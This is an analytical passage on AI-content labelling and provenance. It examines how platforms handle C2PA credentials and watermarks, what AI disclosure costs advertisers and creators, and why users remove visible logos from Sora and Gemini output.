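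The suspicion about engagement has some support, since studies have found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. Deepfakes also draw large audiences. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for topics such as war and elections, and for AI itself, and checked 500 of the posts by hand. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views. Only 14 of the 43 that came from the searches on sensitive topics had a platform label, but it is impossible to tell how many of the 43 still carried a signal the platform could read when they were uploaded. The researchers suggest that people who openly tag their posts as AI may be less likely to strip the marks, in which case creators would be partly responsible for the missing labels.

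Platforms do not appear to go easy on their own AI products to protect their AI businesses. That explanation looked plausible in October 2025, when Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, although TikTok labelled only output from its own tool. By September 2026, all four platforms in the newer test labelled every file made with their own company's tool: Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube. The files they missed came from other companies' tools, with X missing images from Meta AI and CapCut, and YouTube missing a Grok video. The test included only six files made with a platform's own tool, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that companies recognise the formats they know best.

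The timing is also evidence against engagement as the original cause. Facebook and Twitter were stripping photo metadata in 2013, before there were AI labels to avoid. News publishers, who have good reason to prove that their pictures are real, have hardly adopted credentials either, judging by how few Metawatch found. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* cites participants at a June 2026 event who said the standard is hard to implement because it touches so many steps between the camera and the reader. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance* summarises a test that month by AI Identifiers, in which three of nine major platforms accepted C2PA-signed files automatically. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation systems and old publishing software that strips metadata.

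Old engineering explains how the stripping began and why the gaps are so haphazard, but it is a weaker excuse in 2026. Steidl could suppose ten years ago that sites didn't know what their software was doing, but IPTC has been publishing the results since 2013, and companies that help write the C2PA standard can't claim they don't know about it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms", and low priority fits the record better than a plot to hide AI or an inability to label it. Platforms also improved quickly between the audits, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from a lack of effort.

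The placement of AI labels is harder to explain by technical limits. In the 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without opening the description, while TikTok and X showed all of theirs. A platform that has already recognised a post as AI-generated and created a label has done the difficult part, so putting the label a click or two away is a choice. That choice may be considerate if it spares a photographer who retouched one corner of a picture from a prominent notice, but it also loses the platform the least engagement.

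Doubt about the standard itself gives platforms one respectable reason to go slowly. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed C2PA's core protocols with formal methods, which check mathematically whether a design achieves its stated goals. They found that the current specifications fall short of their claimed security, and warned that relying on them too early may mislead users, platforms and policymakers. Rubinlake also cites *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, from the research organisation RAND, as a warning against promising more security than these systems can deliver.

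If an app shows a reassuring badge on any photograph whose credential passes its checks, a forger who can make a false credential pass gets a badge that makes the forgery more convincing. A platform concerned about this might reasonably refuse to present a credential as proof that a picture is real.

An AI notice carries less of that risk because few forgers want their pictures to look artificial, though someone might forge a notice to discredit a genuine photo. Doubts about what a credential proves are a reason to word the label carefully, but not to delete the underlying record, which journalists and researchers need to test a suspect credential. From 2027, California will bar large platforms from stripping standards-compliant provenance data, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*.

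## How much an AI label costs creators and sellers

Once a platform turns a credential into a label, the designer's loss depends on how buyers react. The lamp example used an invented figure of $300 for that loss. The label penalty is the drop in clicks, sales, engagement or trust caused by disclosing AI use. Researchers have measured it in advertising, car sales, crowdfunding, social media and news, and their estimates range from no loss to a loss of nearly half.

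### Clicks on ads

The best-known figure is a 31.5% drop in clicks when viewers were told about the use of AI in ads. It comes from a study by Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University and Vilma Todri and Panagiotis Adamopoulos of Emory University. *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025), from Ghose's business school, NYU Stern, summarizes the study. The researchers compared ads by professional designers with versions modified by an AI image model and with ads the model created from scratch. After a laboratory experiment, they ran ads on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and in apps. Ads created from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than the designers' ads, while the modified ones did no better.

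The 31.5% drop in clicks compares labelled AI ads with unlabelled human-made ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Dataïads' blog post *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* (2025) gives click rates of 3.73% for human-made ads, 4.44% for unlabelled AI-created ads and an estimated 2.56% for disclosed AI ads. Dataïads sells AI advertising software, so it has an interest in the 19% higher rate for unlabelled AI-created ads. The drop from 3.73% to 2.56% matches the reported 31.5%, allowing for rounding. Measured from 4.44%, the drop is about 42%, which is more useful to a seller deciding whether to let a label appear on an existing AI-made ad. The 42% is a rougher figure, though, because the 2.56% seems to cover modified ads as well as AI-created ones.

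The field test was fairly small. It covered cosmetics and beauty brands and recorded 4,026 clicks from 105,999 impressions across ten conditions, an average of about 400 clicks and 10,600 impressions per condition. With two groups of that size, the margin of error on the gap between 3.73% and 2.56% is nearly half a percentage point either way, so the true loss could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than two fifths. The study's abstract, reprinted in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), describes both the 19% and the 31.5% as "up to" figures.

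*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied ads that did not disclose their AI images, using data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. It compared AI and human-made images that the same advertiser had launched in the same campaign on the same day, a sample of 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers. On average, the AI images drew about as many clicks as the human-made ones. People judged more than 45% of the AI ads to be definitely or probably human-made. AI images that people didn't take for AI drew significantly more clicks than human-made ones, but AI images that looked artificial did not. An advertiser can therefore lose the benefit of using an AI image even without a label, if the image looks artificial.

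A carefully designed AI system can also outperform professionals. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a *Marketing Science* study in which one such system outperformed both human designers and an AI model built only to make attractive pictures. A label puts that gain at risk, as well as the clicks an ad would ordinarily get.

### A million impressions

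Suppose the shop with the brass lamp buys 1,000,000 ad impressions, and a human-made ad would get a click rate of 0.7%, close to the Taboola average of 0.71%. If 2% of visitors buy and each sale brings in $50, each click is worth $1. Applying the percentages from the NYU and Emory test gives the following results.

| Ad | Click rate | Clicks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made, no label | 0.700% | 7,000 | $7,000 |
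| AI-made, no label | 0.833% | 8,330 | $8,330 |
| AI-made, with label | 0.480% | 4,795 | $4,795 |

In one line, the revenue that the shop keeps by going unlabelled is

1,000,000 × 0.007 × (1.19 − 0.685) × $1 = $3,535

Of this, $1,330 is AI's advantage over a human designer, and the other $2,205 is how far the labelled ad falls short of the human-made one. If the lamp picture looks artificial, the shop probably keeps only the $2,205. The click rates in the Google test were more than five times as high and would bring the total to $18,800.

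Revenue overstates the incentive, since many advertisers pay for each click. At 60 cents a click, the extra 3,535 clicks would cost $2,121 and leave the shop $1,414 better off. Under the removal condition, with the invented figures from the lamp example (a 50% chance that the signal leads to a label, and $25 in total expected costs), removal has an expected gain of about $707 and an expected cost of $25. At that rate, removal becomes profitable at about 35,000 impressions. A shop that advertises every week therefore has a clear financial reason to remove the signal, while a hobbyist whose picture reaches a few thousand people has almost none.

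The example also assumes that people who click despite a label buy as often as people who click without seeing one. They may buy more often, because the label has already put off people with doubts, or less often, if their own doubts return at checkout.

### From interest to purchase

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on a large car-sales website in Asia that followed buyers through to the sale. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the trial split 152,634 users among seven versions of the site's product pages, with between 21,000 and 23,000 users each. One version had no summary of customer reviews. The other six had a summary that covered either the car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths, and that carried an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or none. The label applied to this short text, not to an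 ad or a picture.

| Review summary | Label | Dealer appointment rate | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | 2.41% | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human | 2.70% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

The AI label on the balanced summary sent more people to a dealer but cut sales by nearly half, from 70 cars to 38. The numbers are small, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The site would have sold more cars with no summary. On the summary that listed only strengths, the label lowered appointments and made almost no difference to sales, 87 against 85. Choi and colleagues say the label boosted purchases in this case, which is true compared with some of the other versions but not with the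 same summary without a label.

Their explanation is that shoppers believed the AI had worked through a great many reviews, so they took its summary more seriously, including the list of weaknesses. The summary made the car seem worth a visit, but with an average price of about $62,000, the weaknesses mattered more when shoppers decided whether to buy. If so, the AI label would lower sales because shoppers trust the AI. A site could avoid this by keeping the label and leaving out the weaknesses, which would be worse for buyers than removing the label. The "Human Editor" label was associated with the most sales in both groups, although the evidence is weaker in the balanced group. If that result holds up, falsely claiming human authorship would bring in more sales than deleting the AI label.

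AI-related crowdfunding projects also seem to have raised less money once AI disclosure became compulsory. In August 2023 Kickstarter began to require creators to state on a project's page whether and how they had used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in AI-related projects with the change in all the others. AI-related projects raised about 25% more than otherwise similar ones before the rule and about 25% less after it. Relative to the other projects, their funds fell by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%.

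The figures depend heavily on how Wang and Liang classified projects as AI-related. They searched titles and descriptions for about 130 terms, from "neural network" to "ChatGPT", and about 15% of projects matched. But only 1,220 of the 20,514 projects that ended after the rule, or 6%, disclosed AI use. Many projects in the affected group therefore seem to have had no disclosure, either because they mentioned AI without using it or because their creators didn't disclose that they had used it. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which is reassuring, but a general cooling towards AI products that year would produce the same pattern, so the 39.8% figure is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

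Since January 2024 the Steam store has required developers of PC games to disclose generative AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports complaints from developers that the label alone brings negative reviews, however little AI a game contains. Developers who admit to some AI use but understate the rest get no credit for being partly open. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) reports that games with a disclosure had more criticism of AI in their negative reviews. Comparing reviews can't show whether players were reacting to the label or to clumsy AI artwork they would have noticed anyway.

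Many developers disclose generative AI on Steam despite any penalty. About one in five games released there in 2025 carried an AI notice, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), which also cites an estimate that the disclosed games grossed $660 million in total. Nobody knows what those games would have earned without the notice.

### Likes, shares and news readers

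On social media, an AI label reduces a post's engagement, which platforms use to decide what to show to more people. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two online experiments by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School. Almost 700 people looked at posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The content stayed the same, so any difference came from the label.

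For emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower with the AI-generated label and 24 points lower with the AI-enhanced one. For factual posts, such as an explanation of a product feature, it was 27 and 13 points lower. People were also less willing to like or share the labelled posts. These effects are large, but the participants were looking at posts for a study, and the researchers say that many real labels are easy to overlook.

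According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube says that disclosing AI does not limit a video's reach or its ability to earn money, and Spotify says that it does not downrank music for responsible disclosure. If so, the penalty starts with how audiences react to the label. Platforms may still end up promoting labelled posts less, because a system that favors posts with many clicks and shares will show them to fewer people once viewers click less.

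News readers responded quite differently in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), a University of Warwick working paper. In the study, 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Each person saw either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI version, with or without a line naming the source. Everyone could then sign up for the site's weekly newsletter.

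The sign-up rate was 36.5% with the uncredited photograph and between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other three groups, so neither the AI picture nor its label made a detectable difference. This seems to be because readers were bad at telling where the picture came from. When asked afterwards, 47.2% of those who had seen the uncredited real photograph said their picture was AI-generated, as did 42.9% of those who had seen it with its agency credit and 45.8% of those who had seen the unlabelled AI picture.

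Readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. That belief may not have caused the difference, because only the pictures were assigned at random. People who already distrust a news site may be more likely to suspect its pictures. The question about the picture also came after the decision on the newsletter, so some people who had declined may have called the picture AI-generated to justify their choice.

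In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025) found that an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate and made readers less interested in the policy. The label did not change how many readers supported the policy or make them more worried about misinformation in general.

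### Tests that found no penalty

The strongest claim that labels are harmless comes from MediaScience, a company that tests advertising. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that the company showed video ads to 900 people in the United States. Some saw a text label in the first three seconds, in seconds four to six or throughout, some saw an icon throughout, and a control group saw no label. Brand choice, memory for the ad, brand recognition, attitude to the brand, liking and perceived production quality did not differ significantly between any labelled group and the control group. The labels did make more viewers aware that the ad was AI-made. A text label in the first three seconds raised awareness by 28%, and one shown throughout raised it by 36%.

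MediaScience has a stake in this result. It ran the study with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that MediaScience developed and that would benefit if advertisers stopped worrying about labels. That doesn't make the finding false. A bigger problem is that the test probably could not have detected a moderate loss. Viewers of the full-length text label scored 49 on memory for the ad, against 36 in the control group. Even that 13-point rise was apparently not statistically significant, so a fall of the same size might not have been either.

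In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred ads written by a language model to ads by human experts, by 59.1% to 40.9%, when both used general persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity. The preference held even among people who correctly identified the ads as AI-written. Guessing that AI wrote an ad is different from reading a label, but the result shows that recognizing an ad as AI-written doesn't always put people off it.

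Weak evidence from a live platform points the same way. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Germany, Poland and Spain during June 2025. About half of the AI videos on TikTok had no label, and engagement did not differ significantly between labelled and unlabelled ones. But the sample included only videos that had reached the top 30, so it would have missed any that labels had pushed out of those results.

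### Why the results disagree

An AI label doesn't hurt creators or sellers if nobody notices it. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) tracked eye movements in a laboratory and found that labels caught people's gaze early and drew attention away from the persuasive parts of the ad. Outside the laboratory, the label may not be on the ad at all. Google puts its AI notice in a "How this ad was made" panel behind a three-dot menu or an information icon. According to Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*, a visible notice appears on the ad itself only in certain places, including the European Union, India and New York. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Sellers probably lose very little where the notice stays behind a menu.

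Whether viewers notice a label can't be the whole explanation, because MediaScience found no loss even though its viewers noticed the labels. The type of content probably matters too. The Copenhagen experiments suggest that people mind AI most where they expected a person, and Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found something similar in a survey. Three quarters of Americans accepted AI help with ideas and early drafts if the business disclosed it, while 62% rejected AI-made people or voices even with disclosure. In the NYU and Emory study, AI-created ads succeeded partly because they drew a stronger emotional response. If a label weakens that response, it removes part of the AI ads' advantage over those made by designers.

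The size of the loss depends partly on how AI use is disclosed. Kerim and colleagues found a larger loss when the wording implied more automation and when the label appeared before the ad rather than later. On Kickstarter, the loss was larger when AI was central to the project and smaller when the creator explained its use specifically and in a personal voice. Praising AI effusively increased the loss, and Wang and Liang's follow-up experiments suggest this was because backers suspected the creator of exaggerating the AI and then doubted the creator's competence. Creators can recover part of the loss by explaining their AI use better, but a platform's standard two-word label leaves no room for an explanation.

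In the Copenhagen experiments, the loss from an "AI-generated" label was about twice the loss from an "AI-enhanced" one. A photographer who retouches one corner of a picture with AI and gets the "AI-generated" label therefore takes the larger loss despite barely using AI. That gives an honest creator a better reason to remove the signal than many dishonest ones have. Showing the label only after the post reduced the loss for AI-enhanced content by about 13 points but did not reduce it for fully AI-generated content, perhaps because people felt misled.

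Another explanation is quality. Duane Varan, the chief executive of MediaScience, argues that disclosure does no harm "if the creative is good". The Taboola data partly support this, since the AI images that did well were the ones people took for human work. But good work doesn't reliably protect a seller from the penalty. On Google's network, AI-made ads were good enough to beat those by professional designers, and disclosure still hurt the AI-made ads badly.

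Surveys can mislead in either direction and don't predict behaviour very well. According to Gallup, 49% of Americans view AI-made ads negatively and 19% positively. PPC Land (2026) cites research in which 73% of younger consumers said that knowing an ad was AI-made would either increase their likelihood of buying or make no difference. Experiments that measured behaviour also produced different results. Clicks on Google's network fell sharply, while newsletter sign-ups in the Warwick paper did not change. The two experiments differed in how much people learned from the label. A reader who already half suspects every news picture learns little from a caption, whereas someone glancing at a shampoo ad may not have thought about AI until they saw the label.

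### From a penalty to a missing signal

All of these experiments and comparisons concern visible labels or pictures that people take for AI. None of the researchers observed a creator removing metadata or a watermark to avoid a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues say only that lower engagement "could disincentivise disclosures". The unlabelled half of the AI videos on TikTok is consistent with that, but the creators may instead have forgotten to tick the box, not known about the rule or used tools that add no signal.

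A creator who removes the signal also may not recover everything a label would have cost. The audience may spot the AI anyway, as it did with many of the images on Taboola, and some viewers will suspect even a real picture of being AI-generated. The full $3,535 in the worked example goes only to a seller whose picture passes for human work.

Advertisers often have no AI label to remove. Google adds the disclosure automatically when advertisers use its own AI tools, but relies on them to declare ads made elsewhere. PPC Land reports that platforms can currently turn Content Credentials into visible labels mainly for ads made with their own tools. An advertiser who uses an outside generator can therefore avoid the label by not declaring the ad, without needing a removal tool. The label penalty probably leads advertisers to skip disclosure more often than to remove signals, at least until platforms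 get better at reading signals from outside tools.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents an economic model of that choice. Creators can avoid AI, use it openly, or conceal it and risk a penalty if the platform finds out. The platform earns a commission on engagement, so it can profit from posts that conceal AI use. Its most profitable penalty may be zero, moderate, or high enough to deter concealment, depending on how valuable the AI content is. The model has not been tested against real platforms' penalties, but it shows why the sanction in the removal condition may stay low even when labels cost creators a great deal.

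On 18 August 2026, sixteen days after the EU's rules took effect, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, which represents the online advertising industry, published voluntary guidance on AI disclosure. The bureau cites the 31.5% penalty to argue against labelling every use of AI and asks for a label only where consumers might be misled, PPC Land reports. Under this guidance, a furniture shop that generates a picture of a sofa from a prompt should disclose it, but a supplement company that places a real photograph of its product in an AI-generated kitchen doesn't need to.

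## Visible logos and the wish for a clean image

Some creators would remove a visible mark even if an AI label did them no harm, because a logo in the corner spoils the picture. In the removal condition, A represents this motive as the value of a clean appearance.

### What is wrong with a logo

Suppose the lamp picture has the small sparkle logo that Google's Gemini puts in the bottom right corner. The logo often hides important parts of an image, according to Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026), so it might cover part of the lamp's base. It also puts another company's brand in the shop's listing, and a customer may wonder what that has to do with the lamp. A client who paid for the picture would probably send it back.

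Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made similar complaints about its moving logo in *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One wrote that the logo made the videos unusable for professional work. Another, who found it distracting, offered to verify their identity and sign a promise against misuse in exchange for clean files. In another thread, *How to remove Sora 2 watermark from the video?*, a user who wanted a clean video for their own project asked whether there was an official export setting or a higher-priced plan.

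A logo can also disrupt later stages of production. In *Regression*, a bug report on Google's developer forum, Lashari wrote that Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, treated the sparkle as an object in the scene when turning still images into video. The sparkle then stayed, moved or warped from one frame to the next. Google's invisible SynthID watermark had not caused this problem.

People can want a visible logo removed without wishing to deceive anyone. A rough test is whether they would accept a clean picture that still carried its hidden signals and had an AI label beside it. The forum user who offered to verify their identity probably would, but the scammers described in 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* would not. The article's examples include fake videos of a child begging for bail money and a woman telling the local news that her polling place has closed.

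A designer and a scammer can upload their videos to the same removal site and get back the same kind of file, so no one can tell from the file why the watermark was removed. 404 Media describes an AI-generated clip in which a woman on the subway proposes to a stranger, who accepts. One copy without a watermark had almost 5 million likes on TikTok. Its maker may have wanted viewers to believe it, or may have thought a logo would ruin the joke.

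### Paying for a clean file

Stock photography worked this way long before AI. Agencies such as Getty Images and Shutterstock print their names across preview pictures so that customers can judge a photo without being able to use it. Customers who buy a licence get a copy without the mark.

AI tools have made it easier to avoid paying. Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* reports that Reddit users were erasing the agencies' marks with a Google model, which then added a small mark of its own. TechRadar's *Worryingly, Google Gemini's new AI image generation features* reports that its reviewer easily removed a watermark with the model, although Imagen 3, another Google model, refuses such requests.

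AI providers have sold clean files in much the same way. When OpenAI released the first version of Sora in December 2024, only subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, not its $20 Plus plan, could download videos without the logo, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024). Runway's *Choose the Right Plan for You* lists "No watermarks" among the benefits of the video company's $15 Standard plan. Luma AI, which makes the Dream Machine generator, puts watermarks on its $9.99 Lite plan but not on its $29.99 Plus plan.

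| Provider | Plan with the logo | Cheapest plan without it | Difference per month | What else the difference buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Sora, December 2024) | Plus, $20 | Pro, $200 | $180 | Sharper video and clips of 20 seconds instead of five |
| Runway | Free | Standard, $15 | $15 | 625 credits a month, all models, 4K upscaling |
| Luma AI | Lite, $9.99 | Plus, $29.99 | $20 | 6,800 more credits, commercial rights |

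Google charged even more for videos without a visible logo. In June 2025 it began adding one to videos from its Veo 3 model, except those made in Flow by subscribers to its Ultra plan, which cost $249.99 a month, according to *Google Veo 3 coming to India soon* (Kumar, 2025). That November it treated images from its Nano Banana Pro image model the same way. In the announcement, reprinted in TechBuzz Ireland's *Google Introduces Nano Banana Pro*, Google said that the sparkle logo would stay for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan, while Ultra subscribers needed a "clean visual canvas" for professional work.

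These price differences are a poor measure of what a clean file is worth, because the higher price also buys other things. Luma AI's Lite plan gives subscribers 3,200 credits for $9.99, and its Plus plan gives them 10,000 credits for $29.99, along with clean files and commercial rights. At the Lite rate of about 0.312 cents per credit, the extra 6,800 credits would cost $21.23, which is more than the $20 difference between the plans. A subscriber who uses all 10,000 credits therefore gets the clean files and commercial rights at no extra cost, while one who needs only 3,200 pays an extra $20 a month for them.

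If a website can erase the logo in seconds, few people will pay $180 a month just to be rid of it, although some will pay something to stay within the provider's terms or avoid damaging the picture. Still, the prices show that several providers expected customers to care about the logo. PiunikaWeb's *Google One AI Ultra users report Veo watermark appearing on videos* (2026) reports that Ultra subscribers complained in March 2026 that the logo had reappeared on their videos. It mentions EU transparency rules and a fault in syncing accounts as possible causes. The fault seems more likely, since the EU rules did not take effect until August.

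An AI logo differs from a stock photo watermark because it also informs viewers, who have no part in the sale and gain nothing when it is removed. A Getty watermark concerns only Getty and the buyer, and nobody needs it after the buyer has paid. When platforms sell clean files, the logo stays on the work of people who pay least, while a well-funded disinformation campaign can buy a plan without it.

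### Sora 2, from launch to closure

PetaPixel pointed out that anyone could crop out the first Sora's logo, which sat in the bottom right corner. Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, had a logo of a little cloud with cartoon eyes that moved around the frame, so cropping it out would have removed much of the picture. OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video would carry this logo at launch, along with C2PA metadata. The company also kept internal search tools that could match a video's images or sound to Sora.

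Sora 2's logo lasted about five days before ways to remove it spread widely online, according to No Film School's *Sora 2's Watermark Can Be Removed*. 404 Media found half a dozen websites that remove the logo and tested three, all of which did so cleanly within seconds. Farid, the Berkeley forensics researcher, called this predictable because people had released removal tools within hours of earlier models' launches.

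In terms of the removal condition, making the logo move made it harder to remove (raising C), but it also raised the value of a clean picture (A), because a moving logo is more distracting than one in a corner. The websites then brought C back down, but A stayed high. OpenAI ended up with a mark that annoyed honest users more than the old one and was no longer much harder to remove.

Other tools added Sora logos to ordinary videos, which could make genuine footage look fake, according to Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025). The article also reports that around 11 October, without announcing it, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers download videos without the logo, including older ones, if they had made them from text alone. The logo stayed on videos made from an uploaded image and on everything made by Plus subscribers. Developers who used Sora through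 OpenAI's programming interface (API) already got files without the logo.

The metadata should have been a backup for anyone who saw a video without its logo. But in tests described in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, one user found C2PA data only in the logo-free files that Pro subscribers downloaded. Files with the visible logo had none, although OpenAI had said that all Sora videos included it. If that was typical, a Plus subscriber who ran a video through a logo-removal site ended up with a file that had no signal attached. This may not have been true of every account, since The Washington Post's reporters found a Content Credential in the Sora video they tested that autumn. OpenAI's search tools might still have traced the video, but they were internal, so viewers and rival platforms could not use them.

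Rachel Tobac, who runs the company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that watermarks were "the bare minimum" and that platforms also needed to detect AI content when people uploaded it. Neither she nor Farid thought that watermarks being easy to remove was a reason to stop using them.

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI was promising less about watermarks. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said that "many outputs" carried the moving logo, which now included the creator's name, and that videos made from photos of people would always have a watermark when shared. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora, which used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Trouble with watermarks doesn't seem to have played a part. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the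 Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the API.

### Google makes its logo optional

Google added the visible logo to its videos in 2025 because ordinary people had no easy way to check for SynthID, as Kumar explained at the time. In July 2026 Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app, asked users for their biggest complaints. Thousands replied, and removing the logo was among the ten most common requests, Android Authority reports. On 14 August, Woodward announced that users could turn the logo off and called the change a "papercut fixed", according to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark*.

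The setting covers images, videos and music made in Gemini and Flow, and Woodward said that Google Search would follow, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. It applies only to new files, all of which still carry both SynthID and C2PA metadata. Google does not offer the choice where the law requires a visible mark, and its help page for Flow says that the mark is automatic in India, South Korea and Vietnam, with no exception for any plan. But Thairath Online's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026) cites reports that Ultra subscribers in those three countries can turn it off. It adds that accounts run by schools and other organisations don't have the setting.

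The best argument for the change is that it removes what is probably the most common reason people tamper with Google's files. Before August, people who wanted a clean image often cropped or edited out the sparkle, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images*. SynthID is designed to survive such edits, but Content Credentials may be lost in an editor that doesn't support the standard. Someone who only wanted to remove the sparkle could therefore delete this signed record by accident. With the setting turned off, they get a clean image with the record intact.

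The removal condition shows whom the change would affect. Suppose the lamp shop discloses that its pictures are AI-generated, so a label would cost it nothing, but it pays the designer $80 more for a picture with no logo. If removal costs $25 in total, as before, the designer gains $55 by removing the logo. If Google supplied clean pictures, A would fall to zero and the designer would lose $25 by tampering. A designer who expects to lose $150 from a label would still have reason to attack the hidden signals. The change would also make tampering more suspicious, since someone who scrubbed a Gemini file could no longer claim they only wanted to remove the sparkle logo.

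The logo was also already a weak signal. It was easy to crop out, and some viewers didn't know what such logos meant. The user who started the Sora forum thread asked people about the Sora mark, and they either didn't recognise it or took it for a video editor's logo. ChatGPT and Midjourney put no visible mark on their images, so a missing logo was poor evidence that a picture was real.

The argument against the change is that the logo was the only signal viewers could see without a tool. Someone who doubts a picture must now save it, sign in to Gemini and upload it, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. The SynthID check recognises only content from Google's own models. Google is making these checks easier, and in the same week it released free software that lets other developers read Content Credentials in their own apps, Search Engine Journal reports. But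 a check helps only people who already suspect something, and most people scrolling through a feed don't investigate. Hardly any users engage even with Meta's AI labels, which take far less effort to open.

The change also helps some people who share misleading pictures. Cropping out the sparkle takes little work, but they would not have bothered, and their audience would have seen the logo. Now Google lets them change one setting once, and every later picture comes out without the logo. Platforms may also lose a clue, since YouTube has labelled at least one video whose only provenance signal was a visible logo.

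Much therefore depends on whether platforms turn the hidden signals into labels, because viewers would learn more from a reliable label beside a post than from a sparkle in the corner of the picture. Platforms still left many files unlabelled when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them in September 2026, so viewers would often have seen neither a logo nor a label on a picture made with the setting off. This matters little for an illustration or a brass lamp but a good deal for a realistic picture of a riot or a politician. OpenAI's rule for Sora kept the watermark on shared videos made from photos of people, where viewers were most likely to need it. That was a better compromise than Google's setting, which makes no such distinction.

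Nobody has published figures on how many Gemini users cropped out the sparkle before August or how many have turned it off since, so the claim that the setting reduces tampering is based on user requests and forum complaints. Better evidence would be a fall in the number of Gemini images that reach platforms with damaged or missing credentials, but platforms would have to count these images before stripping the metadata themselves.

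## The wish not to be identified as an AI user

Someone who only wants a clean picture can turn off Gemini's logo, but that doesn't help someone who wants to keep the AI use from a client, an editor or a teacher. A hidden mark doesn't change how the work looks, so A in the removal condition is zero and the motive comes entirely from qL, the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage. For a student or a freelancer, that damage can be much larger than a few lost clicks.

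### Photographers and "Made with AI"

The first big dispute of this kind involved people who had hardly used AI. In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains that the company began labelling content in May 2024 if the uploader disclosed AI use or if Meta's software found "industry standard AI image indicators" in the file. The label read "Made with AI".

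Photoshop left such indicators after very small edits. The photography site PetaPixel found in tests that using Adobe's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, got the label on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He guessed that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image might have caused it, according to *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*.

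Photographers complained about the label, and Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* described them as "on the warpath". Their anger is understandable, because "Made with AI" under a news photo or a portrait suggests that the scene never happened. Meta acknowledges in a case study, summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, that the labels on minor edits surprised many creators.

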